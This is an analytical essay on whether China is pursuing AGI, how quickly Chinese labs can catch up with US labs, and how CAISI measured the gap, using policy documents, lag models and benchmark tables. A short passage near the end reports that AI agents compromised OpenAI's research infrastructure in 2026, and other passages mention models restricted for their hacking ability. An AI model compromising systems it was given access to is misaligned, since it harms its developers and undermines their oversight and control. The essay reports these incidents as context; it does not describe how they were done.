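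The 2017 plan is also ambiguous, because "general" could describe the AI or the mathematical models. Johnson takes the phrase as proof that general intelligence was a core research target from the start, while Chan considers it a single passing mention. Chan's reading fits the spending better. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the "megaproject" that followed the plan cost only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. Johnson's account is also inconsistent, since he quotes the phrase but writes a little later that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" AGI by name.

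China's top leaders first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general AI") in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The official summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, called for attention to the development of general AI and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. A few months later the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran an explanatory article with the Politburo's phrase as its headline. Such articles show officials how to understand a new slogan. This one contrasted general AI with "specialized AI", which uses a particular set of algorithms for a particular task, and described general AI as being in its "early stages".

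Both Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic treat the article as evidence that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. The passage Chan quotes is weaker evidence for this than they suppose. It describes general AI as "also known as strong AI" and able to generalise "in a human-like way", which is close to what most people mean by AGI. But its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech together and uses what it has learned to handle a new task, which the better chatbots could soon do. Like many people in 2023, including some who built chatbots, the writer may not have distinguished between a very versatile chatbot and a machine with human-level intelligence.

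The spending behind the slogan is more informative. According to ChinaTalk, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots, brain–computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each by 2025, about 1% of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building by early that year. Whatever the ministry thought the phrase meant, it was not preparing to overtake the leading American labs.

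The city of Beijing was more specific in May 2023, when it issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, publish training data and support research on large models. It also called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", in Johnson's translation, through robots and systems modelled on the brain. Chan translates the term in the title as "General-Purpose AI" and thinks the measures hardly differ from ordinary support for the industry.

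Johnson's reading of this document is more convincing. Several local companies had already built chatbots by May 2023, and the city had separate plans to help them, so it would make little sense for the city to look for new paths to chatbots. Many Chinese scientists also propose robots and brain-like systems as routes to human-level intelligence. So at least one important government in China did include AGI, in something like the usual sense, in its plans, even if most of what it paid for was more conventional.

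Other local governments used the phrase more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui each held a "general AI" competition for AI applications. Anhui's attracted more than 300 teams, and winners could receive large subsidies if they set up in the province. Officials who want new businesses and data centres have a reason to use the leadership's latest slogan, so its spread through the provinces is weak evidence that anybody there expected to build AGI.

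Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, when he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The meeting came three months after DeepSeek released R1, and Johnson regards it as a tacit endorsement of AGI. Chan observes that Xi did not mention the term. Xi could easily have done so, since he had already presided over a meeting where it was used.

The State Council's "AI+" opinions, which followed in August 2025, do not mention AGI. They call for AI to "reshape human production and life patterns" and bring about a revolutionary leap in productivity. They also call for AI-driven ways of doing science, which a government hoping for AGI would certainly want. Johnson describes the document's aims as "applied AGI" and "AGI-adjacent", but these are his own terms. He also stresses its milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, but the numerical ones are about adoption.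 The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that had made AGI its benchmark would presumably have set some target for what the models could do.

AGI reached national policy in March 2026, a month after Chan wrote about its absence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examines all 30 of the plan's references to AI, this was the term's first appearance in a major national document since the Politburo meeting of 2023. The paper repeats the warning about translation and interprets the wording as deliberately cautious, because a government still exploring pathways has neither a date in mind nor much confidence in any one method.

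Another part of the plan helps a little in translating *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It calls for "general-purpose large models" to be developed alongside models for particular industries. Since the plan has this separate term for versatile models of the existing kind, *tongyong rengong zhineng* probably refers to something that does not exist yet. Beijing's city government had also used a very similar phrase three years before. The plan's use of the phrase is the best single piece of evidence that the national government has some interest in AGI as American labs understand it.

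It is also one clause in a plan that is mostly about using AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, whereas the new one is oriented towards productivity. The new plan mentions jobs repeatedly, with provisions for retraining and for monitoring AI's effect on employment. The government's economic planning chief also projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output in 2030. Beijing has thus added AGI to a long list of things worth investigating, which is more than Chan found in February 2026 but much less than Johnson claimed.

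### Chips, computing clusters and open models

Chan doubts that the Chinese government is publishing cautious plans to mislead its rivals while running a secret AGI programme, because it lets its technology executives talk about AGI as much as they like. Chan proposes watching what the government does in three areas where a rush to build AGI would be hard to hide.

China's chip imports are good evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry to build AGI. A government in a hurry would let its companies buy as many advanced Nvidia chips as Washington was willing to sell. Beijing has instead urged them to prefer Chinese chips, and Asia Times reported in 2026 that Nvidia had not delivered any of its H200 chips to the ten or so Chinese firms with American permission to buy them. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still saw "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed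 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pattern is poor evidence of Beijing's ultimate aim, because a country that expected a long contest with a hostile supplier would also want to build up its own chip industry.

Chan's next indicator is whether the state gathers the country's computing power in one place. China has a plan for a national computing network, but Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, presents it as a long-term effort to coordinate scattered facilities, many of them in inland provinces. Chan saw no sign that the government was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that China acquired more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among smaller sites where many stood idle.

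That is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but not very strong evidence against a state that hopes its companies will build AGI. The American government has not seized data centres either, and nobody concludes from this that American labs are not trying to build AGI. The indicator would detect only one way of racing, and Johnson describes another, in which state institutions, leading labs and companies work together.

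The remaining indicator has begun to change. Chan argued that a government racing to AGI would want its companies to keep their best models closed, so that foreigners could not study or copy them. In February 2026 Beijing was instead promoting open models at home and abroad, and in March Premier Li Qiang praised Chinese open-source models in his annual report to the legislature.

By July officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the government was considering wider export controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to Pakistan Today's *China weighs tighter export curbs on AI and chips* (2026).

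Such limits would be hard to combine with open models, because a rule against foreign use is nearly unenforceable once a model's parameters are public. The developer of a top model would have to keep it closed, which is the change Chan said would deserve attention.

Both reports described discussions rather than a decision, and other signs that month pointed the other way. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi again spoke in favour of open source and of AI as a public good. Lab leaders there told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their models, though Graylin and colleagues suspected that the labs were too confident that this would last. A government may also restrict exports for reasons unrelated to AGI, as the United States does with jet engines. A model that can find flaws in software is dangerous in an enemy's hands whether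 or not it is a step towards human-level intelligence.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up at each stage of their talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two summits. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

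The September summit produced an agreement to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. It also led to a second dispute over words. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese state news agency's version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)" and does not mention superintelligence. The Chinese text shows only that Beijing had agreed to talk about AI, though someone relying on the American text could conclude that it had formally taken up superintelligence. Even in the American text, "SI" is just a new label for all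 AI.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that AI should not undertake major military action on its own. This goes beyond the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

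These talks are evidence that Beijing takes dangerous AI seriously, but they are only weak evidence about whether it wants to build AGI. A country with no interest in a race has good reason to propose safeguards, and so does one that is behind and wants the leader to slow down. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had no bearing on the competition and that American labs had to keep their lead.

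### How Washington uses the race

The idea of a race has influenced American policy since well before the summits. Chan traces it to Biden administration officials who thought of AGI much as their predecessors had thought of the atomic bomb, and says it became a key reason for restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Its report gave very little evidence that China had such a programme, whereas the original Manhattan Project began with a specific worry about German physicists.

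In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration cited competition for "global dominance" in AI as a reason for faster data centre permits, lighter regulation, and exports of American chips and models to friendly countries. Companies have made similar arguments on their own behalf. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America would lose to China if courts stopped American labs from training on copyrighted work.

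Doubts that China is trying to build AGI weaken the commission's recommendation more than they weaken the *Action Plan*. The commission's proposed programme to reach AGI before China makes sense only if China might otherwise get there first. The *Action Plan* is largely about whose chips, models and standards the world will use, and Beijing is undoubtedly competing over those. Politicians easily switch between the two contests because both are called "the AI race". They can then present a law that would help American companies sell more in Asia as if the fate of the world depended on it.

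Competition with China has also become an argument against slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The effort would need to be international because American law cannot bind a lab in Hangzhou. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation under which a frontier lab might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese labs did not wait as well, each delay would shrink the American lead by up to the length of the delay. American officials who believe that Beijing is racing to build AGI will find this more alarming than those who accept Chan's account.

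### The argument against racing

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that even a self-interested country should not race. They say racing makes disaster more likely because labs have less time to make their systems safe and a nuclear-armed rival that fears permanent defeat may do something desperate. They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as enthusiasts expect, since a lead in AI may not let one country dominate the rest. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

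The usual reply is that a lead makes caution possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country can stop for some months to deal with a safety problem only if it is well ahead of its rivals. Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is similar. This reply has some force, but it assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. American labs are also racing one another, and a lab that is a year ahead of DeepSeek may be only a few weeks ahead of Google.

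Washington's best choice between racing to build AGI and holding back depends on Beijing's intentions. Suppose Washington assigns a value of *a* to both countries holding back, *b* to racing alone, *c* to both racing, and *d* to holding back while China races. If *q* is the probability that China holds back, then holding back is the better choice for Washington when *q*(*a* − *b*) is greater than (1 − *q*)(*c* − *d*).

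If Washington would rather race alone than have both countries hold back, *b* is larger than *a* and no assurance about China will persuade it to hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and many people in Washington talk as though they were in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum in effect deny that *b* is larger than *a*, because they think that even racing alone is dangerous for the country that does it. If they are right, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are, for example, 10, 6, 2 and 0, restraint is worthwhile when the chance that China will hold back is more than one in three. If losing a race to AGI would be a catastrophe, so that *d* is −30, that chance has to be more than about 89%.

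The numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why the two sides can read the same Chinese documents and recommend opposite policies. What is known about Beijing's conduct may well be enough for someone who thinks coming second would be tolerable, but it could hardly satisfy someone who thinks it would end American independence. That person would need to be 89% certain of a rival's restraint, which would take some kind of inspection because a Five-Year Plan can't provide that certainty. Inspectors could probably find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but they would have more trouble detecting a better training method.

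The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, but American behaviour may change it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears. There was some evidence of this in the summer of 2026, when The Straits Times gave concern about Anthropic's Mythos model as one reason for Beijing's new interest in guarding its best models. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April because of its hacking ability.

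## The arguments for and against a late entrant catching up

Beijing and Washington have reason to guard their best models only if other countries can learn from them. Most of the debate about whether China can catch up is over how much a rival can learn, and how soon. Optimists expect methods to spread quickly and get cheaper as they spread. Pessimists point to advantages that spread slowly or not at all, such as computing power, and suspect that AI is starting to help whoever is ahead.

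"Catching up" can mean reaching the leader's current level, which few people doubt Chinese labs will do. It can also mean matching whatever level the leader has reached by then. A follower could reach the leader's past levels every year while always remaining behind.

### Why a follower might catch up

At AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought the probability "actually quite high", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Yao reasoned that once somebody makes a discovery, Chinese companies replicate it very quickly and often do better in particular areas, as they have in manufacturing and electric vehicles.

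Following is cheaper because the first lab to try a method also pays for the failed attempts, without knowing whether any will succeed. A follower knows that the method can work and often roughly how. Yao gave the example of pretraining, which is very hard, but which Chinese teams were confident they could work out within months once others had shown it was possible.

Waiting also makes it cheaper to match an existing model. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $600 million to train today would cost $100 million in a year and about $17 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper.

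Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had a different reason for hope. Tang told the summit that making models bigger still helps, but the gain may no longer justify spending another billion or two. If so, the leaders' extra chips help them less than before, and labs should compete on what Tang calls "intelligence efficiency", the improvement they get for each unit of resources.

The number of Chinese companies, which Gul considers a strength, could also help. If each of 15 labs had an independent 5% chance of making an important discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 54%, compared with 14% for three labs. The real chance is lower if, as Liang Wenfeng complained, the Chinese labs are all doing the same thing.

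Yao's optimism depended on China getting better lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, along with a stronger market for business software and more people willing to take big risks. He was also more confident that Chinese labs could follow than that they could lead. When the moderator asked which company would probably lead the next major change in method, Yao chose OpenAI, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

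### Why the leaders might stay ahead

Lin Junyang (also known as Justin Lin), then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the probability at 20% and called even that "very optimistic". He estimated that the United States has ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He also thought that OpenAI and its rivals put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to serve existing customers.

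This makes the gap in research compute larger than the gap in chips. Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and spends half of it on research, while the Chinese lab can spare only a tenth of its own. The American lab then has 50 times as much compute for research. Lin did see some advantage in having fewer chips, because a lab that cannot waste them has to design its software and hardware to work well together.

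Tang thought the gap with the United States "might still be widening", in ChinaTalk's translation, because Chinese labs were impressing people with open models while most American models were closed, and a lead among open models is weak evidence about closed ones. Geopolitechs gives a milder version, that the gap "may not have narrowed", but Du (2026), in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*, also reported that the speakers warned it could grow. Lin and Tang had commercial reasons to sound more hopeful, which makes their doubts more credible. But they spoke half a year before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 surprised foreign observers.

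Secrecy also protects the leaders. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its methods would be useful to competitors and that it can keep at least some of them private.

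Labs hesitate to publish even their results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures in November 2026 on how well the company's models predict text, after deciding that safety mattered more than denying competitors a clearer picture. The figures do not reveal how OpenAI achieved that performance.

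Chris McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that America's lead may be growing because its labs now use AI to develop their next models. But he also thinks Chinese labs are largely keeping pace in algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek's V4 can take in a million tokens at once, with much less compute than its predecessor needed. If he is right about efficiency, secrecy at American labs has not stopped Chinese labs from learning or reinventing a good deal.

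### How long the lag would be

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. What an AI system can do depends roughly on its effective compute, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines as training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose that the leader has *k* times the follower's compute, that methods improve *g*-fold a year and spread at once, and that the follower's compute grows *c*-fold a year. After *t* years the follower's effective compute has grown by (*gc*)ᵗ. The follower reaches the leader's present level when this equals *k*, so

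*t* = ln *k* / ln(*gc*).

Lin puts the compute gap at between tenfold and a hundredfold. If the gap is tenfold and methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a follower whose compute does not grow would reach the leader's current level in about 15 months. If its compute triples every year, it would take about 10 months. With the same growth in compute, a hundredfold gap would take about 19 months, only twice as long for a gap ten times as large.

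The leader will have moved on by then. If both labs triple their compute every year, the leader always has ten times as much effective compute and the follower stays about ten months behind. Copying faster would not shorten the lag, because copying is already instantaneous in the model. We should therefore expect a steady lag even from a follower that is doing well, and should not take it as a sign that the follower is about to catch up.

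To close the gap with compute alone, the follower has to increase its supply faster than the leader does. If the follower's compute grew fourfold a year and the leader's threefold, a tenfold gap would take eight years to close. If the follower's compute stopped growing while the leader's kept tripling, the lag would lengthen by about four and a half months every year.

Secrecy changes the result in one of two ways, depending on how long it lasts. If each new method reaches the follower *d* years late, the lag becomes

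(ln *k* + *d* ln *g*) / ln(*gc*).

When both labs triple their compute each year, a six-month delay in getting the leader's methods lengthens the follower's lag from about 10 months to 13. The lag grows by less than six months because the follower's growing compute makes up for part of the delay. But if the leader's methods never leak, the follower has to discover its own. If those methods improved only fourfold a year while the leader's improved sixfold, the gap in effective compute would grow by half every year.

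The follower may also have methods that the leader lacks. If these make its training *m* times as efficient, the gap to close is *k*/*m* instead of *k*. Yang Zhilin said at AGI-Next that Moonshot had doubled its "token efficiency", roughly how much its model learns from a given amount of text, with a training algorithm called Muon. If the leaders had nothing equivalent, a doubling would shorten a ten-month lag to about seven. To overtake a leader with ten times the compute, the follower would need methods more than ten times as efficient and would have to keep them secret. A lab that publishes its methods, as DeepSeek does in its technical papers, lets the leader use them too, and with more chips.

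| Leader's compute advantage | Other assumptions | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Follower's compute does not grow | 15 months |
| 10 times | Follower's compute triples each year | 10 months |
| 100 times | Follower's compute triples each year | 19 months |
| 10 times | As above, but methods arrive six months late | 13 months |
| 10 times | As above, but methods spread at once and the follower's own are twice as efficient | 7 months |

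The model probably understates the follower's lag a little, because it assumes that a method helps every lab equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help more as training runs get larger. In Davidson's invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If the improvement grew evenly across that range, a lab with ten times the compute of another would get about 30% more efficiency from the design, enough to add a month to the lag. Several such methods would add more.

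### When AI does the research

The model also assumes that methods improve at a fixed rate. That assumption fails if AI speeds up the discovery of methods, because a lab with better AI would then discover them faster and use them to improve its AI further.

AI already does a good deal of the research work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimated that agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI pays less than that to run its own models, but a lab with few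 spare chips would struggle to give its researchers as much help.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI had found in September that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. So far, agents do much of the work of carrying out research ideas, but people still choose which ideas to pursue.

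METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With every developer's models included, the figure was 1.4. The difference would fit a leader widening its lead, but METR offered other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

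Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. If methods normally improve sixfold a year and training compute grows threefold, effective compute grows 18-fold. To double that pace, a lab has to achieve two years' growth in one year, or 324-fold. If compute still only triples, methods have to improve 108-fold, which would take about 2.6 years at the old rate.

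Finding new methods also takes experiments, which need chips. In Cotra's simplified version, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each of two inputs, research labour and experimental compute. For methods to improve 2.6 times as fast, research labour would then have to be worth about seven times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when a lab finds them faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

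By the same formula, a shortage of chips would still slow down a Chinese lab that had AI research agents. If the agents made its researchers ten times as productive but the lab had a tenth of an American lab's experimental compute, the two effects would cancel. With the same number of researchers, it would find new methods only as fast as the American lab did before adopting agents.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related objection to METR's 80% figure. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have wanted to buy more chips to test their extra ideas. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up. This weakens the case that AI can improve itself through software alone, but it does not improve the prospects of a follower that cannot buy the chips.

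The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation more favourable to followers in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. On a public version of the same index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have started using large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. If so, what looks like AI improving itself is partly a late entrant adopting a known method, and that entrant went on to overtake the leader. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders cannot check, so its view deserves some extra weight, but the public data do not rule out nostalgebraist's.

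In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) gives another reason to doubt the more dramatic forecasts. He compares benchmark projections of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time with company data on real tasks, and finds the projections 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Still, agents don't need to do years of work on their own to help a leader, and OpenAI's success rate on short research tasks doubled in seven months.

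A follower also gets research agents, but later, and the same delay leaves it further behind when the leader is moving faster. If the leader has doubled its pace, a seven-month lag covers as much progress as fourteen months once did.

### Why both sides cite algorithmic progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish. Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used more computation.

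This supports the argument that China can catch up. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a cluster of 30,000 can perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Such a cluster is expensive but well within reach of a large Chinese company. For this reason, backslashN (2026) worries in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that trailing developers may already have enough compute to make dangerous models if good methods reach them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, which may have taken considerably more compute.

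Someone who expects the leaders to stay ahead can cite the same facts. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, and a lab that does not know Anthropic's methods cannot get the same result from the same 10²⁶ operations. The figure also covers only the training of the released models, not the earlier experiments Anthropic ran to find those methods, which used chips too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

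The lag model is consistent with both readings, because faster progress can leave the follower fewer months behind but further behind in capability. In one example, the leader keeps ten times the follower's compute, both labs triple their compute every year, and methods start improving sixfold every six months instead of every year. If new methods reach the follower at once, the lag falls from about ten months to six. If they arrive six months late, the lag falls from 13 months to between 10 and 11, but the leader's advantage in effective compute rises from about 24-fold to 60-fold.

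Kaplan's statement implies that the spread of methods matters more and the size of the final training run matters less. It does not establish how quickly methods spread, so by itself it does not favour either side.

### Whether arriving first would be decisive

Even a leader that stays ahead might gain little from it. The dominance doctrine, which holds that coming first decides everything, depends on AI research speeding up as AI improves. Suppose a leader's AI takes 12 months to double in capability, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a follower goes through the same stages seven months later. When the leader finishes its first doubling, its AI is 1.5 times as capable as the follower's. Ten and a half months later, after the fourth doubling, it is more than five times as capable, although the follower is still seven months behind.

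If good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the leader's advantage shrinks instead, and the follower loses nothing permanent by being late. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, 12 months and then 24, the leader is again 1.5 times as capable as the follower after the first doubling, but only 1.2 times as capable after the second.

Cotra takes the accelerating case very seriously and thinks a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks AI does worst, and thinks compute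 may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed. One year of faster progress at one company is too little to tell which of the two cases applies.

A country with a large lead in software would also need time to turn it into physical products such as drugs or weapons. Lin pointed out that even very good AI for biology has not yet transformed drug development, because researchers still have to run physical experiments and wait for the results. Similarly, a country would have to build and test a new weapon while its rival could see that something was happening. Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a country will gain more from putting good-enough models to use quickly than from having the best one.

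Horowitz's argument is persuasive for leads of the present size. It would be much less persuasive if the leader's AI could do the work of a whole scientific establishment, because whether a follower's AI is good enough depends on what its opponent has. How much a lead of a few months matters therefore depends almost entirely on whether progress keeps accelerating, and people who disagree about that tend to talk past each other when they discuss the lead.

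A leader may also have to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, a model still in development, because it might be able to hack. Compute for experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59% the following week, though researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models. A two-week pause shortens a lead only slightly, but the labs with the most capable models will run into such problems first, and a follower can learn from their accidents as well as their successes.

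### The facts in dispute

How long a useful method stays secret matters most. DeepSeek's efficiency and Anthropic's redactions are both relevant evidence, but neither shows how many months that takes, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a follower copied a method or found it independently. If methods usually spread quickly, the leaders' secrecy delays Chinese labs by a few months, but if some important methods never spread, Chinese labs could lose the race.

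Catching up also depends on how much compute each lab can spare for research and whether the ratio between American and Chinese labs is growing. Lin's estimate of ten to a hundred times is a wide range, and it covers all American and Chinese compute, not just the part used for experiments. American labs publish little that would narrow the range, and Chinese labs that rely on smuggled chips have even less reason to disclose how much they have.

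The two sides also disagree about whether Chinese labs will invent methods that the leaders lack. In the model, this is the only way for a follower with fewer chips to get ahead. Yao thought Chinese researchers still preferred safer problems. Lin thought wealthy people in China preferred safe investments, but he saw a greater willingness to take risks among the youngest members of his team.

Nobody outside the leading labs knows how much faster their research is becoming. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's progress has clearly sped up if its unreleased models are counted, but that its public models alone leave room for doubt. Comparisons between American and Chinese labs mostly use released models, so they could miss a growing lead.

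## How far behind the Chinese labs are

Estimates in 2026 of how far the best Chinese models were behind the best American ones ranged from six weeks to nine months. Some people gave the gap as a percentage instead, in one case about 3%. They were often describing the same few models, but disagreed because they tested different skills, converted scores into months differently, or made the comparison just before an American lab released a better model.

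### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026).

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas. Two of them, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, have private questions, so a lab is unlikely to have trained its model on the answers. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench is CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in a different language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison.

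| Area | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 44% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (private) | 46% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% |
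| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% |

CAISI could have averaged these scores, but an average treats a point on an easy test as equal to a point on a hard one. Instead it borrowed item response theory from the study of school examinations. The method estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question counts as hard if only strong students get it right, and a student counts as strong for getting hard questions right. Here the students are AI models. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

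*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)),

and a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gives the five areas equal weight, so three mathematics contests together count for no more than one test of hacking.

It then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

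To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI plotted the scores of the leading public models from each country against their release dates, this time using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and fitted a straight line for each country. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind the American one. V4 fits this estimate, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

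### Objections to CAISI's estimate

V4 is within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests. Nearly all of its deficit comes from the other three, where it trails by 33 to 39 points. Each area counts equally, so those three tests carry half the total weight of the nine. CAISI built two of the three, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions in PortBench. CAISI also had to estimate V4's hacking score from part of the test.

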